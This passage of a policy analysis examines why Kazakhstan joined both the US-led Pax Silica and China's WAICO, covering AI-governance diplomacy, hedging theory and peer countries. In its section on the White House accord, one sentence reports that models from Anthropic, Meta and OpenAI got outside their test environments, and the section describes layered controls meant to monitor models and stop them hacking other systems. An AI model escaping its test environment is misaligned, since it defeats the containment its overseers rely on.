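According to the RUSI commentary, Kazakhstan joined both groups to gain access to technology and a say in the rules. Since July 2026 it has sought influence over the rules through WAICO, the United Nations and the G20. It has gained seats on international bodies, hosted a summit and won an invitation to another, but there is no clear case yet of it changing a rule that other countries or foreign companies follow.

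### Tokayev's case in Shanghai

President Tokayev told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July that "no country should remain only a consumer of Artificial Intelligence." He said every state should be able to build its own digital infrastructure and institutions, according to *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) on the presidential website, Akorda. He wanted AI governance to cover the whole chain, from semiconductors and data centres to ethics and education. This broad scope suits Kazakhstan, which has much to contribute on energy and minerals but little on the most advanced models.

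Tokayev said WAICO could become "a vital pillar of a universal AI governance architecture". He proposed common standards for testing and certifying AI systems, more compatible national rules, and safeguards against deepfakes, fraud and cyberattacks. He also wanted a permanent expert platform on regulation, standards and ethics, and a network of AI schools under WAICO.

The testing standard is the most concrete of these ideas. It would set out what a developer has to measure, how to measure it and what result counts as a pass. An approved laboratory would then certify the system. If WAICO's members recognised one another's certificates, a Kazakh company could test its product once and sell it in every member country. Kazakhstan could also ask for tests in languages such as Kazakh, because a model's safeguards may work less well in a language with little training text.

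A founding member has the best chance of influencing such a standard before anyone has drafted it. Later negotiators usually amend an existing draft instead of starting again, so whoever supplies the draft decides much of what they discuss. Founders can also influence which subjects WAICO takes up first and which experts it consults. But Kazakhstan is only one of 38 signatories, and WAICO's voting rules are not public. Kazakhstan also competes with other members, such as Iran, which has proposed an AI ethics department.

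WAICO may also write few rules. According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), China says the organization will focus on practical partnerships and building skills and capacity in developing countries. Kazakhstan's official reasons for signing, listed in Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, also concern access and capacity and do not include influence over rules.

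Kazakhstan nevertheless does want to influence AI rules, and did before it joined either group. In October 2025 Yerzhan Ashikbayev, the first deputy foreign minister, called for the "equitable participation of all countries in shaping our shared future", according to Qazinform's *Fair AI for all* (2025). He also said Kazakhstan was ready to take an active part in the UN's dialogue on AI. WAICO gives Kazakhstan a formal way to pursue this aim. Pax Silica has no body that adopts rules, so the RUSI commentary's claim better explains why Kazakhstan signed up to WAICO in Shanghai than why it signed up to Pax Silica in Washington.

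### What the companies promised at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Tokayev calls the "Washington model" and has drawn on in his campaign. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

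The accord asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are also meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
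2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The provision on hacking responds to recent cases, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which their models got outside test environments.

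All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties or means of enforcement. The accord also does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still comply. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the arrangement. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

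### The proposal for a UN treaty

Three days later, on 2 October, Tokayev told his AI council that the Washington model "could serve as the basis for an international treaty" under the United Nations. In the remarks, published in Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to present its vision for international AI regulation at G20*, he argued that AI's risks cross borders and require governments and companies to act together. He offered Kazakhstan as a platform for talks and asked the council's members to submit concrete proposals as soon as possible. Kazakhstan would then present its vision at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

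The proposal fits Tokayev's approach at home. On 1 October he had told a technology forum in Astana that AI rules should be "strict, but not excessive" where safety and rights are at stake, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Seeks to Take Trump's AI 'Washington Model' Global* (2026). He also warned that heavy regulation would drive companies and capital elsewhere. The treaty would place little burden on Kazakhstan, which has no company that develops the most advanced models. The proposal also let Tokayev praise one of Trump's initiatives ten weeks before attending a summit as his guest.

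To turn the accord into a treaty, governments would have to commit to making their developers adopt the four layers, because a treaty binds states and the accord contains companies' promises about their own conduct. Governments would also have to agree on which models the duty covers, who approves the auditors and what the auditors test for. The accord leaves the questions about auditors open. Tokayev's July proposal for common testing standards could help, because auditors in different countries would need a shared method. But Washington is unlikely to accept a method written in WAICO, so Kazakhstan would probably have to take the idea to a UN body or another neutral forum.

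American opposition is the most serious obstacle. Qazinform's *Trump and AI leaders sign voluntary AI safety pact* reported that the Trump administration has resisted international or supranational rules on AI, arguing that too many restrictions could weaken the country's technological lead. The accord appeals to the White House largely because companies police themselves, and a treaty would end that. China might welcome a larger UN role, but no Chinese company signed the accord, and Beijing has little reason to adopt a text that Tokayev has named after Washington. The people Tokayev asked for proposals are not all from the American side, however, since Kazakhstan's AI council includes Kai-Fu Lee of the Chinese company 01.AI.

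The same Qazinform report says that twenty countries and the European Union recently called for more global coordination to keep AI under human control and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. They are the treaty's most likely supporters, although they would probably want stronger obligations than the companies accepted in Washington.

#### The Miami summit

The G20 summit is due to take place on 14 and 15 December 2026, so Tokayev has yet to present the initiative there. Kazakhstan is not a G20 member. According to *Tokayev Prepares for G20 Summit in Miami Amid Deepening Kazakhstan-US Ties* (Omirgazy, 2026), it will attend for the third time, after St Petersburg in 2013 and Hangzhou in 2016, each time at the host's invitation.

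Guests can speak at G20 summits, but the members negotiate the final declaration and adopt it by consensus. Even a favourable sentence in that declaration would not start treaty negotiations. To get a treaty, Kazakhstan would have to persuade the UN General Assembly or another UN body to open negotiations, and then persuade enough states to sign and ratify the result.

No draft of the Kazakh initiative appears to be public, and recent preparations have dealt with the wider relationship with the United States. On 18 November Tokayev discussed the trip with his special representative for negotiations with Washington and told him to strengthen the two countries' partnership. In *Kazakhstan's deputy PM*, an opinion article that Newsweek published on 5 December, Madiyev (2026) argues that countries able to build their own AI applications also create new markets for American technology. The summit's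 host will probably find this commercial argument easier to accept than a treaty.

### Seats and meetings elsewhere

Kazakhstan has also sought influence in bodies that neither superpower leads. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, invited AI minister Zhaslan Madiyev to be a founding member of its AI for Good Global Commission. The commission has more than 40 members from governments, international organisations and companies, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Zhaslan Madiyev Joins the AI for Good Global Commission*. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, founder of the software company Salesforce, chair the commission.

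The commission first met in Geneva on 8 July and discussed trustworthy AI and wider access to technology. The seat gives Madiyev regular contact with people such as Jensen Huang, which may be useful for business as well as diplomacy. But the government describes the commission as a place to develop practical solutions and mentions no power to adopt rules. Governments and companies negotiate the ITU's technical standards line by line in separate study groups. Kazakhstan would influence those standards more by sending engineers to the study groups than by having a minister on the commission.

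Madiyev also spoke in July at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where he called for cooperation based on inclusivity and interoperability. Almost every government can support these principles, so it is hard to tell from them what rules Kazakhstan would want.

On 6 November Tokayev and King Abdullah II of Jordan hosted a summit on AI security in Astana. It was the Aqaba Process's first meeting in Central Asia. The king launched the process in 2015 to counter terrorism and violent extremism. The presidents of Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan attended, along with Kyrgyzstan's foreign minister and the speaker of Azerbaijan's parliament, according to Trend's *Astana hosts Aqaba Process summit on artificial intelligence security*.

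Security officials have good reason to discuss AI, which extremists can use to produce propaganda or plan attacks. The Aqaba Process brings together heads of state and security chiefs to compare threats and coordinate responses, so it is better suited to sharing intelligence than to regulating developers. Libnanews' *Jordan-Kazakhstan* (2026), written before the session, found no common rules, data-sharing system or operational protocol in the official announcements. There is no sign that the summit produced any. It did let Kazakhstan raise AI security with its neighbours' leaders, whose governments might later support a joint position at the UN.

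### Kazakhstan's AI law and foreign developers

Kazakhstan can directly set rules only for its own territory. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, makes the owners of AI systems responsible for labelling synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, sound or video. A label can be a notice that people see or a hidden mark that software detects. Labels are usually easiest to add when the system creates the content, so it makes most sense to give the duty to whoever runs the model.

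In an Astana Times opinion article on Kazakhstan's dual partnerships, Alekeyev points out that most of the widely used AI generators belong to foreign companies that signed the White House accord. Kazakhstan therefore has to negotiate with these companies over labels and deepfakes. Its contract with OpenAI for teachers' licences gives it some influence as a customer. Kazakhstan could also fine a company or block its service, but a fine is hard to collect from a firm with no assets in the country, and blocking a leading model would hurt the Kazakh businesses that use it.

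The law is easier to enforce on systems that run inside Kazakhstan. The government can instruct the agencies that use AlemLLM to label what it produces. If a Kazakh bank downloads Llama and builds a chatbot on it, the bank is probably the owner of the resulting system, and Meta has no part in running it.

If foreign companies label their content as Kazakhstan's law requires, they may be doing so because of rules elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty, and China has required labels since September 2025. A developer that builds the feature for those much larger markets can switch it on for Kazakhstan with little extra work, which would benefit users there.

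Ziyatov, a representative of an industry association that helped draft the law, said in The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Seeks Balance Between AI Innovation and Regulation* that the drafters were adapting practices from the United States, Europe and developing countries. This is sensible for a small market, since unusual requirements could deter companies. It also means the law has so far done more to bring foreign ideas into Kazakhstan than to spread Kazakh ones abroad.

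A larger role in international rules would also have a drawback. Smyshlyayeva, a Kazakh lawmaker, warned in The Astana Times' *AI Could Enhance Kazakhstan's Global Competitiveness, Yet Challenges Remain* that signing any international act that imposed restrictions, even ethical ones, would limit the country's technological development. She still considered regulation necessary for safety and for attracting investment. Her warning applies more to a WAICO standard that Kazakh startups would have to meet than to the Washington model, which is aimed at the most advanced developers.

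### The argument from structural power

Alekeyev makes the most developed case that Kazakhstan can gain influence despite its dependence on foreign technology. He starts from the distinction between relational and structural power that the British political economist Susan Strange drew in *States and Markets* (1988). Relational power is the ability to make someone do what they would not otherwise do, while structural power is the ability to set the framework within which other states and companies make decisions. Strange argued that structural power comes from control over security, production, finance and knowledge.

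In AI, the United States and China control most of the production and knowledge. Countries like Kazakhstan supply land, energy and raw materials on terms they did not set. But Strange also argued that structural power leaves weaker states some choice among options that others have defined. Alekeyev adds that AI's norms, institutions and meeting places are still forming. A country without chips or leading models can therefore still suggest a principle, draft a text or offer a venue, and it is more likely to influence the rules now than after the institutions have settled.

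Alekeyev thinks Kazakhstan does this by giving each superpower a different role. Washington gets norms and a platform to promote them, while Beijing gets an institutional presence. This describes Tokayev's behaviour well, since he praised WAICO in July and the American accord in October. However, Alekeyev treats the Washington model as the normative side of Pax Silica, which overstates the connection. Trump and six companies signed the accord, and the other Pax Silica governments had no part in it. Kazakhstan could have endorsed it without joining Pax Silica.

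The history of the law of the sea supports his general argument. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. Malta had no means of mining the seabed, yet the principle was included in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982. Industrial countries, which had the technology, objected to the convention's mining rules, and in 1994 governments rewrote much of that section to satisfy them. The United States still has not joined the convention.

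AI rules may be harder for an outsider to influence than deep-seabed rules were. No company could mine the deep seabed commercially in 1967, so governments had years to negotiate. AI companies already have products in use around the world, and their technical choices become common practice before diplomats meet. The six companies in the White House accord have also reserved the writing of best practices for their own meetings, where Kazakhstan has no seat.

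### What Kazakhstan has changed so far

Kazakhstan's clearest influence on an international AI text predates both memberships. In its Tianjin Declaration of September 2025, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian group that includes China and Russia, took note of a proposal to use Astana's Alem.AI centre to drive innovation. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces the passage. Taking note of a proposal is among the weakest diplomatic responses because it commits nobody to act. The passage also promotes a Kazakh institution and does not change any rules on AI.

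Tokayev had wanted Kazakhstan to join the preparations for WAICO since August 2025, and the country may have influenced the agreement during them. However, no published account attributes a clause to Kazakhstan, and the final text still reflects a Chinese plan. WAICO has not announced a testing standard or an expert platform like those Tokayev proposed in Shanghai. This is weak evidence that his proposals will fail, because the agreement is less than five months old and international standards often take years.

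Kazakhstan's record as a host is a better guide to what meetings alone can achieve. In a speech published by Akorda, Tokayev recalled that the country had hosted parts of the Iran nuclear process, talks on Syria and meetings between Armenia and Azerbaijan. The Syria talks produced an important memorandum on zones of reduced fighting, which Russia, Iran and Turkey signed in May 2017. Hosting earned Kazakhstan goodwill and a reputation for neutrality, but the countries with forces or allies on the ground decided the terms.

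Kazakhstan has done more in nuclear disarmament than in AI. In 2015 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on a nuclear-weapon-free world, which Kazakhstan had proposed and which came about largely through Kazakh diplomacy. Kazakhstan has no standing in AI comparable to its unusual authority on nuclear weapons, which came from having suffered decades of Soviet nuclear tests and given up the weapons it inherited.

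Tokayev's 2020 proposal for a UN agency on biological safety is closer to his AI treaty, since it also asks governments to create something new in a field where Kazakhstan is not a leading power. In 2025 the agency did not yet exist, and Ashikbayev was still presenting the proposal as a Kazakh initiative.

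## Why Kazakhstan joined both when other countries have not

Few countries were in a position to join both groups. WAICO is open to any state, but Pax Silica is for partners the United States trusts. Besides the United States, Pax Silica has 24 signatories, twelve of which are American allies through NATO or Pacific defence treaties. These allies have little reason to annoy the United States by joining WAICO. Several WAICO members, such as Russia, Iran and Cuba, had no realistic prospect of an American invitation. That left a small group of governments on good terms with both the United States and China, and all of them except Kazakhstan signed one agreement or neither.

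Kazakhstan has long hedged between major powers, which explains why it wanted close ties with both the United States and China. Hedging does not fully explain why it signed both documents, because other hedging states get American and Chinese technology without signing both.

### How hedging differs from taking sides

The Malaysian political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik, in *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, defines hedging as a way for a state to seek insurance when both the stakes and the uncertainty are high. A hedging state does three things at once:

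- It actively signals that it is not taking sides, so that neither power drags it into a conflict or abandons it.
- It spreads its economic and strategic ties, so that no single partner can coerce it.
- It pursues policies that offset one another, such as deferring to a power on one issue and defying it on another, so that it has something to fall back on.

Kuik contrasts this with two ways of taking sides, balancing and bandwagoning. A state balances when it joins one power against another that it fears, mainly through alliances and arms. It bandwagons when it sides with a rising or threatening power for profit or safety, mainly by deferring to it politically. In AI, Kazakhstan would be balancing against China if it joined only Pax Silica and removed Huawei from its networks, and bandwagoning with China if it joined only WAICO and let Beijing choose its suppliers.

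Scholars disagree about what counts as hedging. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) note that some use the word for a position between balancing and bandwagoning, while others use it for a policy that combines economic engagement with fallback security arrangements. Simón and Figiaconi (2024), in *Better safe than sorry*, want a narrower meaning, because otherwise almost every country would count as hedging, even Japan, which trades heavily with China but clearly balances against it. They limit hedging to states that stay unaligned in security, either by avoiding security ties with the competing powers or by keeping similar ties with each.

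By that standard, Kazakhstan was not hedging when it signed the two AI documents, because neither created a security arrangement. Kuik's broader definition is more useful, since a supplier that withholds chips can do serious harm without any military threat. But the narrower definition is a reminder that the signatures alone do not insure Kazakhstan, which is protected only where it could turn to another supplier.

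Kuik also explains that governments rarely admit to hedging because the word suggests indecision or duplicity, and using it would show a partner that they do not trust it. Officials prefer labels such as "neutral", "non-aligned" or, in Kazakhstan's case, "multi-vector". This may be one reason Astana has not publicly answered the American warning about rival initiatives, since to defend its position it would have to explain what it is insuring itself against.

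### When hedging works

Korolev's *When Hedging Fails* judges hedging by whether a state keeps its territory and its freedom to make its own decisions. It identifies three conditions that affect whether hedging succeeds. Hedging is easiest while the outcome of the great powers' contest is still uncertain. As their rivalry hardens, a smaller state increasingly needs protective options, and its leaders need the prudence to judge both the rivalry and those options correctly.

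Korolev's two cases of failed hedging are Georgia under Mikheil Saakashvili and Ukraine under Viktor Yanukovych, both former Soviet republics that hedged between Russia and the West. Ukraine is the closer parallel for Kazakhstan because its case also involved two memberships. Yanukovych negotiated an association agreement with the European Union while Russia pressed him to join its customs union. He suspended the European agreement in November 2013, mass protests drove him from office, and Russia seized Crimea. Korolev finds that Malaysia and Vietnam, by contrast, have kept their territory and much of their autonomy without choosing between the United States and China.

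Ukraine could not legally have joined both arrangements in full, because members of a customs union share a common tariff and cannot lower it for the EU on their own. Kazakhstan's two AI texts contain no such contradiction. The stakes are also much lower, since nobody is threatening Kazakhstan's territory over AI. But the State Department's October statement makes the two memberships look more like alternatives, and a similar change made Ukraine's position so difficult.

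On Korolev's first condition, Kazakhstan still has some room to work with both sides. American companies lead in chips and in the most advanced models, but the best Chinese open-weight models are only some months behind, so a government cannot be sure which suppliers it will need in ten years. Washington also has not said clearly what it would punish.

Kazakhstan can protect itself only partly, since it has alternatives to American models but not to Nvidia's chips. It has prudently avoided a public quarrel with Washington. Its offer to host a WAICO office and President Tokayev's welcome to the Russian companies Sberbank and Yandex are riskier, because they give American officials more reason to doubt Kazakhstan and their benefits are still uncertain.

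### Two large neighbours and many earlier commitments

Kazakhstan is the only Pax Silica signatory that borders both Russia and China. Its border with Russia runs for about 7,600 kilometres, and most of its oil exports reach the sea through a pipeline across Russian territory. It cannot risk treating either neighbour as an enemy, and the United States is too far away to protect it from them.

The events of early 2022 showed both the value and the danger of Kazakhstan's ties with Moscow. During violent unrest in January, Tokayev asked the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), a Russian-led military alliance, for help. Kukeyeva writes that its troops arrived on 6 and 7 January and had all left by the 19th. The deployment, the alliance's first of its kind, helped restore order but raised concerns about Kazakhstan's dependence on Russia. Five weeks after the troops left, Russia launched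 its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Kazakhstan refused to recognise the breakaway regions of Donetsk and Luhansk, but it did not leave the alliance or join Western sanctions. In December 2022 it adopted a law requiring a licence to export goods with possible military uses, so that it could keep trading with Russia without being sanctioned itself. Kukeyeva sees such measures as the core of Kazakhstan's newer approach, which relies less on declaring neutrality and more on rules, institutions and backup transport routes.

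Nargis Kassenova calls Kazakhstan's approach a double hedge, according to *Kazakhstan's Double Hedging Act*, the Davis Center's summary of her work. Kazakhstan leans towards China to protect itself against Russia, and towards the United States, the European Union, Turkey, the Gulf states, Japan and South Korea to protect itself against both neighbours. On this reading, joining Pax Silica was part of that protection, not simply an attempt to stand halfway between Washington and Beijing. The American tie also offsets a dependence on Chinese technology that worries Kazakh officials, though they say little about it in public.

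The two AI memberships follow a long series of parallel commitments:

- **Defence.** Kazakhstan signed the treaty behind the CSTO in 1992 and joined NATO's Partnership for Peace, a cooperation programme for non-members, two years later.
- **Trade and transport.** Xi Jinping launched the Belt and Road, China's global infrastructure programme, during a visit to Kazakhstan in 2013. Kazakhstan embraced it while also helping to found the Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union.
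- **The Middle East.** In November 2025 Kazakhstan announced that it would join the Abraham Accords, the American-brokered agreements between Israel and several Muslim-majority states. It has kept good relations with Iran.

Kazakhstan has also tried to hedge within its relationship with China. Its railways carried about 32 million tonnes of freight to and from China in 2024 through two border crossings, and a line to a third should open by 2027. Kukeyeva sees this as insurance because a blockage at one crossing would no longer stop traffic. It protects Kazakhstan against local delays but not against a decision by Beijing to stop traffic, because China controls the other side of all three crossings.

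Kazakhstan's decision to join the Abraham Accords is probably the best guide to how it approached Pax Silica. It had maintained diplomatic relations with Israel since 1992, so joining the Accords changed little in practice, but it pleased President Trump. Signing the Pax Silica Declaration likewise won American goodwill and required no immediate action.

### Four explanations for the two signatures

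These commitments show that joining both was typical of Kazakhstan, but not what the government hoped to gain. Observers and officials have suggested that it wanted technology or status, acted out of diplomatic habit, or saw few drawbacks to joining. Each of these motives would lead Kazakhstan to behave somewhat differently in future.

#### Technology

The most common explanation is that Kazakhstan needs technology from both powers. RUSI and the Government of Kazakhstan both support this explanation, and the ministry said when Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica that it wanted to make components for batteries, semiconductors and energy storage. This need explains why Kazakhstan deals with both Nvidia and 01.AI. It explains less well why Kazakhstan joined both organisations, because American export licences do not depend on Pax Silica and most of the Chinese contracts predate WAICO.

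The government may still have expected membership to help it get technology. It would support this explanation if Pax Silica signatories got chip licences faster than similar countries outside it, or if members got American loans or Chinese computing time that other countries could not. If Kazakhstan continued to get the same treatment as Uzbekistan, which belongs only to WAICO, technology would look more like the public justification for joining than a result of it.

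#### Status

Kazakhstan may also want recognition as a middle power, a country too small to dominate but able to influence others. Kuik reserves the term for states that can put forward an idea, work with others to turn it into regular cooperation, and give that cooperation some weight in world affairs. Kazakhstan's behaviour in WAICO fits this ambition. It signed as a founder, hoped to host the first meeting and proposed that the organisation develop testing standards.

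A desire for status explains Kazakhstan's membership of Pax Silica less well than its membership of WAICO, because Pax Silica has no offices to fill or votes to win, although Kazakhstan could present itself as the first member from Central Asia. The clearest evidence that Kazakhstan wanted status would be its willingness to take on a real burden, such as paying for a WAICO office, for visibility alone. If officials lost interest after the summits, that would also suggest they mainly wanted recognition.

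#### Habit

An article by ANKASAM, a Turkish research centre, describes the two signatures as Kazakhstan's multi-vector policy applied to AI. Kazakhstan's ministries have spent three decades joining rival groups and may simply have done so again. They also tend to stay in groups when membership becomes awkward. In 2022, Tokayev denied rumours that Kazakhstan might leave the Eurasian Economic Union, and his government has instead sought changes to how the union shares customs revenue.

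Kazakhstan may have joined both out of habit, but it does not join every group that invites it. In October 2024 it said it would not apply for full membership of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes Russia and China, and it settled for partner status. So officials weigh the drawbacks of at least some invitations. If internal records showed little discussion of how Washington would react to WAICO, that would support the habit explanation, while a detailed assessment would count against it.

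#### Low cost

Kazakhstan may also have joined both because there seemed to be almost no downside. Neither text was known to forbid joining the other group, and the AI ministry expected no negative consequences from WAICO. The Times of Central Asia noted in August that dual membership had caused no open conflict until the American draft letter emerged. Kazakhstan had already signed both documents by then.

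If Kazakhstan joined both mainly because it had little to lose, it should become more cautious as the risks grow. It might delay ratifying the WAICO agreement, send junior officials to meetings or quietly drop its offer to host an office. Ratifying despite a specific American penalty would show that it valued membership for other reasons. The evidence so far is mixed. Tokayev kept praising WAICO after the warning, but there is no report that Kazakhstan has ratified the agreement.

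The best explanation of why Kazakhstan did not stop at one is that signing had few drawbacks, though a government still needs a reason to sign even a harmless document. Kazakhstan's need for technology made good relations with both powers important, and signing was an easy way to please each of them. Status probably added to WAICO's appeal. If this is right, Astana made two fairly easy choices in June and July rather than one bold one, and Washington added to the drawbacks afterwards.

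### What similar countries have done

The rivalry puts similar pressure on many states, but they have responded differently. *Theorizing Hedging* (Kuik, 2026) offers a general explanation. In its Indo-Pacific cases, outside conditions largely explain when a state starts or stops hedging, while domestic factors explain how it hedges. The table shows where five comparable countries stood in early December 2026. China has not named WAICO's thirty-eighth signatory, so the entries for non-members are slightly less certain than the others.

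| Country | Pax Silica | WAICO | American technology | Chinese technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Signed | Signed | Nvidia chips, Meta's Llama models | Huawei networks, 01.AI's models |
| Uzbekistan | No | Signed | Seeks chips and advanced models | Seeks cheaper open models |
| Indonesia | No | Signed | Nvidia chips | Chinese suppliers in 5G networks |
| Singapore | Founding signatory | No, but considering it | Nvidia chips, a new Anthropic office | Alibaba's Qwen, as the base for a national model |
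| United Arab Emirates | Signed | No | A Stargate data centre for OpenAI | Qwen, as the base for a university's model |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | Nvidia chips | An open model behind Humain's platform |

**Uzbekistan** is Kazakhstan's closest counterpart. An aide to its president said in August that it wanted access to both powers' technology, and Eurasianet reports that he also promised to keep choosing the best AI products regardless of origin. Uzbekistan borders neither Russia nor China and has been more selective about joining blocs. It left the CSTO in 2012 and is only an observer in the Eurasian Economic Union. This gives some support to the idea that Kazakhstan's habit of joining blocs matters, but it is unclear whether Washington ever invited Uzbekistan into Pax Silica. If it did not, the difference may reflect American choices more than Uzbek ones.

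**Indonesia** has said it would like to be in both groups. "We should be able to be part of both," said Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of its National Economic Council, according to the Associated Press report in Business Standard. Indonesia has nickel and copper, which the AI industry needs, and about fourteen times Kazakhstan's population. If Washington admitted Indonesia while it remained in WAICO, Kazakhstan's position would be much safer, because the State Department would find it hard to object to one dual member while welcoming another.

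**Singapore** helped to found Pax Silica and said in October that it was considering joining WAICO. *Southeast Asian Responses to U.S.-China Tech Competition* (Kuik, 2024) found that Singapore had to some extent excluded Chinese suppliers from sensitive technology, namely its 5G networks, while working with China in other areas. In November 2025 its national AI programme released a language model based on Alibaba's Qwen, so it uses Chinese AI without belonging to WAICO. Singapore can also wait to join, because it already has strong ties with both powers and Beijing would value its membership at any time.

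Vietnam shows that WAICO membership does not require a country to buy Chinese equipment. It signed the agreement although it had long kept Chinese companies out of its 5G networks, a policy it began to relax in 2025.

The **United Arab Emirates** has gone furthest towards Washington among the hedging states in the table. The Emirati company G42 removed its Huawei equipment, which Washington considered dangerous. The government has signed both Pax Silica declarations, and Abu Dhabi is the site of a large data centre in Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure programme. But in 2025 G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released a reasoning model that they ran on American chips and had built on Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone could download.

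**Saudi Arabia**, which belongs to neither group, is the clearest evidence that membership is unnecessary. It has an agreement with Nvidia to expand its computing power, and in September its AI company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese open model, which it could download without a treaty. The kingdom got the chips through its own money and its close relationship with the Trump administration, so Kazakhstan could not simply copy its approach.

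Countries have not needed to join WAICO to receive Chinese finance either. AidData, an American research laboratory, has found Chinese official grants and loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. It lists Nigeria, Ghana and Bangladesh among the leading recipients, and none of them is on WAICO's published list of members. Most of this money predates WAICO, so China could still favour members in future.

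### Bargaining power or a precarious spot

In the same Associated Press report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution uses the term "swing countries" for those that both powers want to win over. Beijing's search for partners gives these countries some power, because they can ask each side for better terms when the other is also making offers.

Such bargaining works only if the country's choice matters to both powers and it could credibly choose either. Kazakhstan meets the first condition fairly well, because it has uranium and other minerals and because its membership helps China show that American partners can join WAICO. It meets the second less well, because switching from Nvidia to Huawei would damage its own plans for Ekibastuz, and it could not credibly turn against China. Washington and Beijing can also spend the same money and attention on other swing countries, such as Indonesia,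 and the more of these there are, the less either power needs to offer any one of them.

Simón and Figiaconi argue that a great power usually tolerates hedging by a state whose location or strength could tip the outcome of a war, because pressure might drive that state into the rival camp. For example, both Britain and Germany accepted Dutch neutrality before the First World War. Britain preferred a neutral Netherlands to one occupied by Germany. Germany wanted Dutch neutrality to protect the flank of its planned march on France and to keep a supply route open if Britain blockaded German ports. To protect their neutrality, Dutch politicians would not tell even their own army chief which country to prepare to fight.

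American officials could reason, as Britain did about the Netherlands in the First World War, that a Kazakhstan in both groups is better than one in WAICO alone. But they have less reason to be accommodating. Kazakhstan is unlikely to decide a war between the United States and China, so losing it would hurt the United States far less than losing the Netherlands would have hurt Britain. Tolerance of Dutch neutrality also had limits. In 1917, when the Dutch tried to restrict German trains carrying material for trenches in Belgium, Germany forced them to back down. American officials might similarly tolerate Kazakhstan's seat in WAICO but not Chinese access to its Nvidia chips.

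Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard's Davis Center, is less optimistic than Chan. She accepts that "everyone is hedging" and that Kazakhstan benefits from American and Chinese investment, but she thinks it is in a "very precarious spot". Other experts in the report warn that countries may soon have less freedom to choose between the two powers. Kassenova expects the same if American and Chinese technology continue to separate. She suggests that Kazakhstan could work with other middle powers, especially Turkey, the Emirates and Singapore, to resist being forced to choose, although she expects it to have limited influence on the process.

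Siding with one power would not protect Kazakhstan from losing access to advanced AI. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue that even Britain and Germany depend for advanced AI on "the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". The order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's leading models in June also applied to American allies. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) therefore recommends "sovereign AI" strategies, which let a country influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests. For Kazakhstan, this means having models that it can run and modify itself, though it would still depend on other countries for chips, as even much richer countries do.

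Chan and Masalimova are both right, but about different stages of a deal. Kazakhstan has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, as it does with its minerals. It becomes vulnerable once a data centre needs regular supplies that only one country can license. The two memberships do little to reduce that dependence. They also give American officials an objection that they cannot make to Saudi Arabia, which uses technology from both powers but has joined neither group.
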